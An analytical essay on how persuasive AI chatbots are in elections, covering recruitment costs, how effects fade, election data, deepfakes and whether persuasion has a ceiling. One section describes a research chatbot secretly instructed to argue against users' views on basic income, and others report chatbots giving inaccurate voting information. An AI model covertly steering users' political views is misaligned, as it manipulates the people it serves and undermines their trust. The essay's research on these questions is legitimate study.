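If chatbots and advertisements are about equally persuasive, the cheaper way to persuade voters is whichever costs less to put in front of them. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot, two of which used advertisements on Meta's platforms.

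| How they recruited people | Recruitment spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Set price per person | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

The cost per conversation includes about 5 cents for running the model. The researchers assumed that conversations persuade 5% of people in the long run, so each persuaded voter costs as much as 20 conversations. Five points is close to the average effect across the experiment's three survey statements after five weeks. The effect on the statement about college fees was about 7 points, which would cut the cost per persuaded voter by more than a quarter.

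For advertisements, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. But participants in the experiment had to watch the whole video and were instructed to pay careful attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain one day after someone saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

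Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of the effect measured in a survey would reach the ballot box. This reduces the advertisement's lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, which cost $100. News coverage has repeated the resulting comparison with chatbots. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published version's figures as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

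### How the ranking reverses

Chatbots came out cheaper because the researchers kept 1% of the advertisement's effect and 100% of the chatbot's. The same calculation gives very different costs when more or less of each effect survives:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |
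| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 14% (median expert answer) | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement from the bottom row and the chatbot from the top row. Within any row, the chatbot costs about 50 to 75 times as much as the advertisement, because a conversation costs that much more than a view. Even a chatbot that keeps its whole effect is more expensive than an advertisement that keeps more than about 2% of its own.

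The cost of persuading a voter also depends on the price of advertising. The $50 figure came from practitioners who had bought non-skippable YouTube advertisements during the 2024 election, but according to data from Google, these advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At Google's prices, persuading one voter would cost $5 to $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived.

Chen and colleagues chose the lowest expert answer because field experiments often find minimal effects in real campaigns and experts tend to be overconfident about predicting persuasion. They concede that keeping the chatbot's full effect may overstate its persuasiveness. They compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than people recruited through Meta. They also suspect that Meta users responded unusually well because the advertisements came from a university.

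These choices make sense for estimating how large an advantage chatbots could have. Even with nearly every assumption in their favour, chatbots cost about half to three-quarters as much as advertisements. But the figures are poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper, because advertisements come out cheaper under the median expert's answer. Better models alone would not change that. Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advertisement on college fees, a small gain compared with the fifty-fold difference in the cost of contact.

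The researchers' other conclusion, that advertisements are easier to scale up, also depends on the discount. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, while their paid Meta campaign, extended to half of American adults, would gain 57,000. Advertisements would gain far more votes than that only if more of their effect survived. At 14%, the YouTube campaign would gain about 294,000. Prolific is certainly too small, with about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for some 5,500 votes.

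### People who don't want to talk

Estimates that leave out recruitment can make AI persuasion look almost free. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI debaters that use personal information and made-up statistics, estimates that debating everybody in a town of 50,000 would cost about $50, assuming that they are all "approachable online". At Chen and colleagues' Meta prices, 50,000 conversations would cost $130,000 to $180,000, and it might not be possible to buy that many. The unpaid advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations, or about one for every 260 accounts. At that rate, the town would produce about 190 conversations.

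Offering a dollar roughly tripled the response, but many people took the money without replying to the chatbot. The researchers gave out 168 gift cards, but only 102 people typed anything, so at least 66 recipients typed nothing. In the median chat, the person saw only the chatbot's opening question, which contained no argument. The cost estimate of $53 per persuaded voter also counts anyone who typed one message as having had a full conversation. Requiring at least two messages leaves 73 conversations and raises the estimate to about $73.

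People who start talking to an AI may be happy to continue. In the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns without losing their pay, yet the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average. Those people had already agreed to take a survey, though, so this is evidence about keeping people's attention, not getting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the difficult one, and the Meta results fit that view.

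### What survives outside the survey

To measure how much the setting matters, researchers need to test the same message on similar people in the laboratory and in the field. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) did this with a newspaper experiment, randomly assigning people to a laboratory or field version. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites their experiment, among others, as evidence that persuasion experiments find larger effects than appear in the real world.

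Messages will probably have a smaller effect outside a survey, because people may pay less attention to them and trust them less. Someone waiting for a YouTube video may look away during the advertisement, and someone texting with a campaign may be cooking dinner. Hedrih points out that participants in a scientific study may see an AI as neutral, but people are less likely to see a candidate's chatbot that way. The size of the reduction may also depend on the format. A person who types several replies is presumably paying attention, so a chatbot's effect may shrink less than an advertisement's. None of the 12 experts gave an estimate for chatbots.

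The effect shrinks further over time, but not at a steady rate. About 40% of the British chatbots' effect remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, 14% remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left almost nothing. These figures come from different studies on different issues, but they suggest that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

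A campaign could avoid most of this fading by waiting until the last few days to contact voters. But field experiments on general elections have found that contact in the final two months has little persuasive effect, so the campaign may have to choose between a larger early effect that fades and a small late one.

### When the other side persuades too

In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (2022), the political scientist Druckman treats competition as part of the setting in which persuasion happens, because the winner of an election often depends on which side persuades more people. As with television advertising, equal efforts on both sides could leave the result unchanged.

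None of the AI experiments described so far had two chatbots argue opposite sides with the same person. Researchers therefore don't know whether the effects would cancel out, whether the last chatbot to speak would win, or whether hearing both would make people harder to persuade.

An estimate that subtracts both fading and the opponents' gains can also count the same loss twice. In the five weeks between a conversation and a follow-up survey, some participants will have heard the opposing case from friends or the news, so part of the fading that researchers measure is due to rival persuasion.

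Net one-sidedness will probably be low in a well-funded race, where both campaigns can buy the same AI models. It could be close to 1 for a local ballot measure that only one side campaigns on, or inside a popular chatbot whose owner favours one side.

### When people already talk to chatbots

The costs above assume that a campaign has to persuade people to open a chat, but many people now do so on their own. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a Virginia state report on chatbots, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people worldwide talk to general-purpose chatbots each week.

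Without recruitment, a conversation costs only the 5 cents for running the model, the same price Chen and colleagues assumed for one view of an advertisement. The chatbot would then cost the same as the advertisement in every row of the table, or less if it were more persuasive. But a campaign doesn't control what ChatGPT or Claude tells people, so the saving goes mainly to the company that runs the chatbot, or to someone who can influence that company.

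*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* tested what such a company could achieve. The researchers built a chatbot platform using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

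The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. On that question, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote.

The product formula helps explain the tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Among people who heard it because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, or 19% of the open conversation's effect. Multiplying 0.51 by 0.19 gives about a tenth, so poor exposure halved the effect and the weakness of what people heard reduced it by another factor of five.

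Exposure was low even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money. The chatbot raised basic income in 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Abortion or immigration would have offered far fewer openings, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

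The argument was probably weak because the chatbot mentioned it only in passing, in a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction, opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60% of the shift remained three weeks later. Repetition didn't obviously help, since the third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more.

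The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity for the subject to come up in the day before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was twice as large, at 0.14 standard deviations. But those people might differ from the others in ways unrelated to timing.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or bring up politics more often, but it might lose users. Even people who used the restrained version were more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the experiment.

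A one-point effect could still matter nationally. If half of American adults used a single chatbot with this instruction as often as the participants did, a national vote on basic income would move by about half a percentage point. That is 40 times the gain in the texting example, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly two points. The estimate also assumes heavy use, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers would expect a smaller effect in a contest between well-known candidates. The chatbot would also have few chances to influence such a contest, because elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

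## Can election results show whether AI has changed votes?

A chatbot that moved a national vote by half a percentage point could decide a close election, but nobody could tell from the result alone, because many other things affect it, including the economy, the candidates, advertising and turnout. A candidate who wins by 2 points after an AI campaign might have won by 1 point without it, or by 3 if the campaign put voters off. To know which, researchers would need a good estimate of how the same election would have gone without AI.

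Most of the information needed to estimate AI's effect on votes is missing. American officials record who voted, but not how those people voted or whether they had asked a chatbot for help. AI companies have their users' conversations but no record of how those users voted. People who consult chatbots also differ from people who don't, so comparing how the two groups voted would mix the effect of AI with the effects of age, education and interest in politics.

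Even a transcript of a voter's conversation with an AI may not show whether the AI changed their vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. She asked Claude for strategic voting options, and it advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. If Taylor then voted for Bass, Claude may have changed her vote, or she may have been about to choose Bass anyway.

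### How large a shift would stand out?

In September 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Suppose that all of them do so and that they vote at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose also that AI raises support for the same candidate by 2 percentage points among them. The candidate's share of the whole vote then rises by

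0.21 × 2 = 0.42 percentage points

This calculation uses the product formula from the previous section and assumes that the effect does not fade and that the other side persuades no one. If all the new supporters come from a single rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by 0.84 points.

The survey behind the 21% figure had 2,140 respondents and a margin of sampling error of ±2.9 points, about seven times the shift in this example. A survey of the same kind would need about 102,000 respondents (2,140 × (2.9 ÷ 0.42)²) to reduce that margin to ±0.42 points. Averaging many polls also reduces random error, but it doesn't remove mistakes that pollsters share, such as misjudging who will turn out.

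Another weakness of comparing polls with results is that a gap between them can reveal only persuasion that happened after the last poll. If a chatbot changes a voter's mind in September, she will tell a pollster her new preference in October and vote the same way in November, so the poll and the result will agree even though AI changed her vote.

To move the electorate by 2.9 points, AI would have to move the 21% who consult it by about 14 points. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for opposing sides produced a gap of at most 10 points in people's stated votes, measured straight after the conversation. AI could therefore be as persuasive in a real election as in that experiment and still not produce an obvious polling error.

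### Data that could reveal an effect

Logs of chatbot use by area would at least show where exposure was high. Anthropic publishes the share of Claude conversations on each of nearly 1,200 topics by state and month. To protect users' privacy, it omits figures based on too few conversations. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used these data for a natural experiment, comparing eight states that held congressional primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held theirs later, all with enough data. Politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May in the first group, but barely changed in the second. The estimated effect of a primary was about a 20% increase in the political share.

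With only eight states, this could have been a fluke, so the researchers repeated the calculation for 210 topics. Only two rose more than politics in the states with May primaries, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the study measures how elections affect the use of AI. To find out how AI affects elections, researchers need something that changes how much people use AI without changing their votes in any other way.

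A staggered product launch could show whether AI has changed votes, much as the uneven spread of Fox News did for television. Suppose a company offers a free chatbot in half of American counties before an election, and this raises the share of voters who consult it from 10% to 30%. If consulting it moves people by 2 points, the vote in those counties shifts by an extra 0.4 points. Vote share also changes between elections for other reasons, and these changes vary by county. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the sample-size formula gives about 880 counties per group. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, which is enough in principle. However, the study would need more counties than the formula gives, because neighbouring counties tend to swing together, and the company would have to choose the counties at random or nearly so.

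An outage is less promising. If 3% of a region's voters would have consulted a chatbot on the day it failed, and doing so would have shifted their vote by 2 points, the outage changes the region's vote by only 0.06 points. Many of those voters would also ask a different chatbot, or the same one a day later.

Researchers could instead invite a random half of a group of voters to use a chatbot. Suppose the invitation raises use from 20% to 50%, and support for a candidate is 0.6 percentage points higher among the people invited. Dividing 0.6 by the 0.3 increase in use gives an average effect of 2 percentage points among people who used the chatbot because they were invited. This works only if the invitation doesn't affect votes in any other way. Detecting the 0.6-point difference would require about 109,000 people per group, or about 21,000 if the researchers already had a measure of vote intention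 that had a correlation of 0.9 with the final choice. Because the ballot is secret, they would also have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted.

Smaller studies of this kind can detect larger effects. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues, who invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation to use a chatbot that discussed the parties' positions. Sevi reported "big effects on knowledge", but an experiment of that size could easily miss a 2-point effect on votes.

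### Fake recordings and real votes

Many claims about AI and elections start with a fabricated recording or image, often called a deepfake. Evidence that a deepfake existed is much easier to find than evidence of who saw it, and evidence that it changed votes is even rarer.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, a fake audio recording went viral in which a pro-European candidate seemed to be planning electoral fraud. The pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won. Simon and Altay (2025) say in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the recording's effect is unclear. They cite an analysis by Nadal and Jančárik, who argue that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia can explain both why the recording spread and why Fico won. If so, both could have happened even if the recording changed nobody's vote. But this doesn't show that the recording had no effect. To measure its effect,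 researchers would have to compare people who heard it with similar people who didn't, which is difficult because those who heard it may already have been more likely to support Fico.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with about 63% of the vote. She might have won by slightly more without the video, so her victory doesn't prove that it had no effect. Similarly, Fico's win doesn't prove that the Slovak recording worked.

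Exposure was easier to count in New Hampshire in 2024, where up to 20,000 voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Turnout records are public, so a researcher with the list of numbers called could compare those voters with 20,000 similar people who got no call. The comparison could reliably detect a fall in turnout of about 1.4 percentage points, or 280 people. In Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*, Bruce Schneier of Harvard calls such incidents significant but says they don't seem to have decided elections. If the calls kept a few hundred people at home, they could have been significant without changing who won.

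For most of the 2024 elections, the available evidence is a count of AI-generated material. Simon and Altay collected these figures:

| Place | What researchers or companies counted | How much was AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
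| EU and French elections | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation identified by fact-checkers | Less than 1% |

These figures are good evidence that AI fakes did not flood the elections. They are weaker evidence about exposure, because they don't measure how many people saw each item, and fact-checkers can count only what they notice and recognise as AI. Voter surveys are no better, because people can mistake real images for fakes and vice versa. In *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, Motyl and Gurley cite a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content. Fact-checkers' counts also leave out private conversations with chatbots, the kind of persuasion that most of the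 recent experiments tested.

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had come first with about 23% of the vote. The court's Ruling 32 cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Intelligence documents released two days earlier described coordinated accounts and paid influencers promoting Georgescu on TikTok. Many Romanians clearly saw the campaign, but neither tactic requires AI. The court was judging whether the election had been fair, so it did not need to estimate how many votes had been changed.

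Georgescu's result also greatly surprised pollsters, most of whom had put him in single digits. But the size of the polling error doesn't show what caused it. Voters who decided late, supporters whom pollsters failed to reach, anger at the established parties and the TikTok campaign could all have contributed.

In experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues showed that chatbots could change how people said they would vote, but these experiments can't show how many other voters had similar conversations.

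### Were the fears overblown?

Simon and Altay argue that fears about AI-generated misinformation swaying elections were overblown. To influence an election, such misinformation has to be produced, get voters' attention and change their minds. AI makes the first step easier, but they think attention is the main obstacle, because voters already receive more political messages than they can take in. Misinformation was also easy to produce before AI, since anyone can put a false caption on a real photograph. People who want such material can already find plenty of it, so producing more won't necessarily lead anyone to consume more.

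They expect persuasion to be difficult even when a message reaches people. They cite the small effects of campaign contact and the 2020 social media experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements per person, with little effect. They also doubt that people will change their politics to match an AI companion's, because there is little evidence that people do so even for a long-term romantic partner.

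People tend to choose partners who already agree with them, as Simon and Altay note, which leaves few differences for persuasion to remove. This weakens the comparison with chatbots, whose users may have chosen them for help with cooking or job applications, without considering their politics. The advertising experiment is a better guide to repeated messages than to conversations, which moved opinions further than written messages in the British experiments.

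Simon and Altay say that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, the effect would probably have shown up in polling discrepancies or unusual patterns of voter engagement. They conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but not subtler ones. Quite a large effect per person could have gone unnoticed, because only 7% of people in a survey they cite used generative AI for political news and information. If AI had moved every one of them by 12.5 points in the same direction, as the minimum-wage chatbot did in a paid survey, the electorate would have shifted by about 0.9 points. The lack of a visible disruption in 2024 is therefore good evidence against mass persuasion that year, but we can infer little from it about how persuasive chatbots are to the people who use them.

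The share of American adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and the share using AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15% (AP-NORC, 2026). Most of the experiments in which chatbots clearly changed opinions appeared after Simon and Altay's July 2025 paper. These developments make a measurable effect on votes more plausible in 2026 than in 2024, but they don't show that one occurred.

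### How voters used chatbots in 2026

Estimates of how many Americans consulted AI about the midterms differ by a factor of five. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the lowest, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) includes the highest, from the National Conference on Citizenship. The estimate from a May survey, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, falls in between. The last column shows how far the electorate would move if AI moved everyone who consulted it 2 points in the same direction.

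| What people said | Share | Reported by | Shift in the electorate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green | 0.16 |
| They have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% | Labow | 0.20 |
| They are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | 0.30 |
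| They have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue | 21% | Labow | 0.42 |
| They have used AI to look up election information | About 40% | Schaul and Duncan | 0.80 |

Much of the variation probably comes from how the surveys word their questions. "AI" can include the summaries above search results, while "chatbot" may not, and some surveys count people who only planned to use it. Records of actual use vary even more. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler put the figure between 5% and 18% in conversations with Grok and a collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. People use these products for different purposes, those who donate their chats may be unusual, and researchers may define politics differently.

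The records are more consistent about what people wanted. Nagler found that they asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. Only 3% of the political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. Many voters also seem reluctant to ask for advice. In Verasight's March survey, *Views on AI in elections*, 63% of adults said they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

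A chatbot may still persuade a voter who asks only for facts, since she may learn something about a candidate that changes her mind. This is most likely in races she knows little about, and several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they relied on chatbots for lower offices that get little news coverage. Those races are a good place to look for any effect of AI on votes in 2026, but they tend to have few polls to compare with the results.

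Chatbot conversations would not all push voters in the same direction. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually voted Republican but avoided candidates from Donald Trump's movement, and it compared the candidates on the issues he raised. He described it to NPR as "just kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI, warned that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings. A chatbot that does this for everybody could make people more certain, and perhaps more likely to vote, without favouring either party overall.

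*MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that AI exerts a constant push on voters. In answers collected during the 2024 US campaign, the traits that chatbots associated with each candidate shifted over time, and the answers were sensitive to steering. If AI switched 2% of voters to the Democrats and another 2% to the Republicans, it would change 4% of votes, but the election results wouldn't show it because the changes would cancel out.

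### What the chatbots told voters

Chatbots can affect an election without persuading anyone if they give people the wrong deadline or polling day. In research commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, analysts asked seven AI products common voter questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

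Other tests gave both better and worse results. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton found about 92–95% of answers on eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting to be accurate. In a harder test for The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, which required them to work out the congressional district. The chatbots failed to name a district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Some guides included a Senate race that did not exist. States United's *AI and Elections* found ChatGPT's and Google's answers incomplete and inconsistent, though accuracy was improving.

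Four of the five chatbots NPR's reporters tested also gave them lists of candidates to vote for, at least when pressed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). That test shows what a determined user could get, but such conversations with Claude rarely ended in advice in the spring (3%). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report, which also covered the study of seven AI products.

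In Labow's survey, 12% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, then as a rough estimate, about 0.7% of adults would have received a misleading answer. Fewer would have lost their vote, since many would check elsewhere or vote correctly anyway. If the errors affected both parties' supporters equally, they would barely change the result. But the products served Spanish speakers less well. On the same voting questions, 32% of requests in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

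## Can these measurements establish a ceiling on persuasion?

Election results can't show how many votes AI has changed so far, let alone how many it could change, which depends partly on AI systems that don't exist yet. Debates about the future of AI persuasion often focus on whether there is a ceiling, but people use "ceiling" to mean at least four different things.

| What "ceiling" can mean | Example | What it limits |
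| --- | --- | --- |
| The end of the answer scale | Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 | What the questionnaire can record |
| The best result so far | The AI's 13.9 points in the first two British studies against human persuaders | Nothing, since a better persuader could beat it |
| The level at which a fitted curve flattens | About 12 points for single messages from models without persuasion training | What one kind of improvement can achieve |
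| A limit set by human psychology | Unknown | Every possible persuader, for given people under given conditions |

Researchers can partly avoid the limit imposed by the end of the rating scale by counting how many opponents change sides. In the British contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Some of them would have crossed the midpoint anyway, since someone who answers 48 at first may answer 52 15 minutes later. The AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points over the humans is more reliable, because this variation affects both groups.

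A flattening curve does not establish a psychological limit. In the study of model size and single messages, the curve flattened at 12 points, and Bocconi University drew a hopeful lesson: "If we know the ceiling, we can prepare." But conversations with AI have moved British participants by 13 to 16 points, although the people and issues were different from those in the study of single messages.

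### Why an experiment gives only a lower bound

The psychological limit is the largest average effect that any possible persuader could have on the same people under the same conditions. It follows that

ceiling ≥ effect of any persuader that researchers have tested

A weaker result never lowers this bound. If one chatbot moves people's views by 12 points and the next by only 3, the ceiling is still at least 12. To establish an upper bound, researchers would have to test every possible persuader or have a good reason to think that no untested one could do better.

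Even a lower bound on the ceiling is uncertain. In Massachusetts, chatbots moved strong opponents of the psychedelics measure by an estimated 14.8 points, but the confidence interval started at 6.0, so the cautious conclusion is that the ceiling for those voters was at least about 6 points. Picking the highest estimate from dozens of studies would also reintroduce the winner's curse.

### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

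One argument for a low ceiling starts from evolution. Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which gives others many chances to mislead them. Listening is only worthwhile if people can catch enough of the bad information, so they propose that humans have mental mechanisms for doing this. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) describes how these mechanisms lead people to reject a message that clashes with what they already believe, unless its source has earned their trust or it comes with good arguments. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes in his book *Not Born Yesterday* that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers.

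Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, which is critical of Mercier's book, accepts that people resist new ideas by default but argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work. Results from the British contest partly support that criticism. Participants were hardly any more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. People may be good at noticing that a claim conflicts with what they know, but that doesn't help when they know little about the subject.

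The theory also makes exceptions for trusted sources and good arguments, and an AI assistant could be trusted and argue well. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years and usually found it right about tax forms and recipes has some reason to trust it about the minimum wage. So the evolutionary argument gives us reason to expect a low ceiling for strangers and mass messages, but much less reason to expect one for an assistant with a good record.

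Sceptics also point to the limits of past attempts to influence people. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for ways to control minds in the 1950s and 1960s without much success, though its research was not very careful. Hypnosis seems to work mainly on people who want it to. Campaign contact in general elections persuades almost nobody. Famous politicians may owe their success more to timing than to a transferable skill, since few have repeated it in a different political setting.

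The best election evidence about a supposedly extraordinary persuader comes from Adolf Hitler's speeches between 1927 and 1933. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) compares how the Nazi vote changed in places where he spoke and in places where he didn't. The University of Konstanz's summary reports that the party chose its locations sensibly but that the speeches made a negligible difference to its vote. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise* reports one exception, the 1932 presidential run-off, when his rallies added one to two percentage points in the areas where he held them. That campaign lasted only a month, and his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances.

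This is good evidence against the idea that a gifted speaker can win over whole towns, but weaker evidence about how much a speech moves the people who hear it. If one local voter in ten heard a speech and the local vote rose by half a point, the listeners moved by 5 points on average. Many of them were presumably supporters already. Newspaper reports of the speech would also have reached the towns he skipped, which would shrink the measured difference.

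A more general argument is that some skills have little room for improvement. A careful child can play noughts and crosses about as well as anyone, whereas chess players improved for centuries before computers far surpassed them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses. They argue that people are hard to predict, which leaves a large "irreducible error" that no skill can remove, and that trained humans are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

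*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says that evidence is already falsifying this prediction and cites the experiment in which GPT-4 out-debated ordinary people. That experiment doesn't test the prediction, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier tests for this reason, including one in which participants could lose a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity willingly. The British contest has the same weakness, because participants who changed their opinion of a policy lost nothing and those who donated gave up at most £1.

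The contest is evidence against the broader claim that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion, because the AI beat even elite debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform humans where speed matters, as in chess, but think speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Speed may matter in typed persuasion, though, because the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human.

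In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) suggests a different kind of limit. If models start to push lies, he expects people to trust them less and the persuasive effect to fade. Quiz takers who rejected one of Claude's false answers followed it less often afterwards, which partly supports him, but they had to notice the error first. This limit is probably strongest on questions where people soon learn the truth and weakest where they may never learn it, such as the long-run effects of a minimum wage.

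### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

People who expect a high ceiling tend to describe it in terms of trust rather than points on a scale. In a demanding test, researchers would warn participants that they were about to talk to an AI with a realistic face, which might lie and could show them convincing fake videos, and then let them talk to it for as long as they liked. If half of them came away trusting the AI above all their other sources of information for the next few days, it would be a highly competent persuader.

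Two easier tests allow the AI months instead of a single session. In one, a person has an even chance of growing attached to an AI companion, which then influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. In the other, a person comes to rely on an assistant because it is usually right about things they can check, then also believes it about things they can't check and lets it choose and summarise their news. These persuaders don't have to change a belief permanently, as long as they bring the person back before the effect wears off.

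Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. If bribery, blackmail and drugs count, the ceiling is high, since a credible offer of a million dollars would change what many people do. An AI with a large budget could make that offer, but so could anyone else with the money. It is harder to say what words, images and a relationship can achieve without threats or rewards.

Close relationships can sometimes change people a great deal. Some cult leaders have got followers to give up their savings and cut off their families. In a better direction, Daryl Davis, a Black American musician, befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of them left it. Like experiments, these cases set lower bounds, because they show that somebody has moved that far. But most people who meet a cult recruiter walk away, and there is no control group to show how many of the Klan members would have left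 anyway. Cult leaders also have tools that a chatbot lacks, including physical isolation and a group of other believers. The cases therefore suggest that the ceiling is high for some people under some conditions, but they don't show how many people that is.

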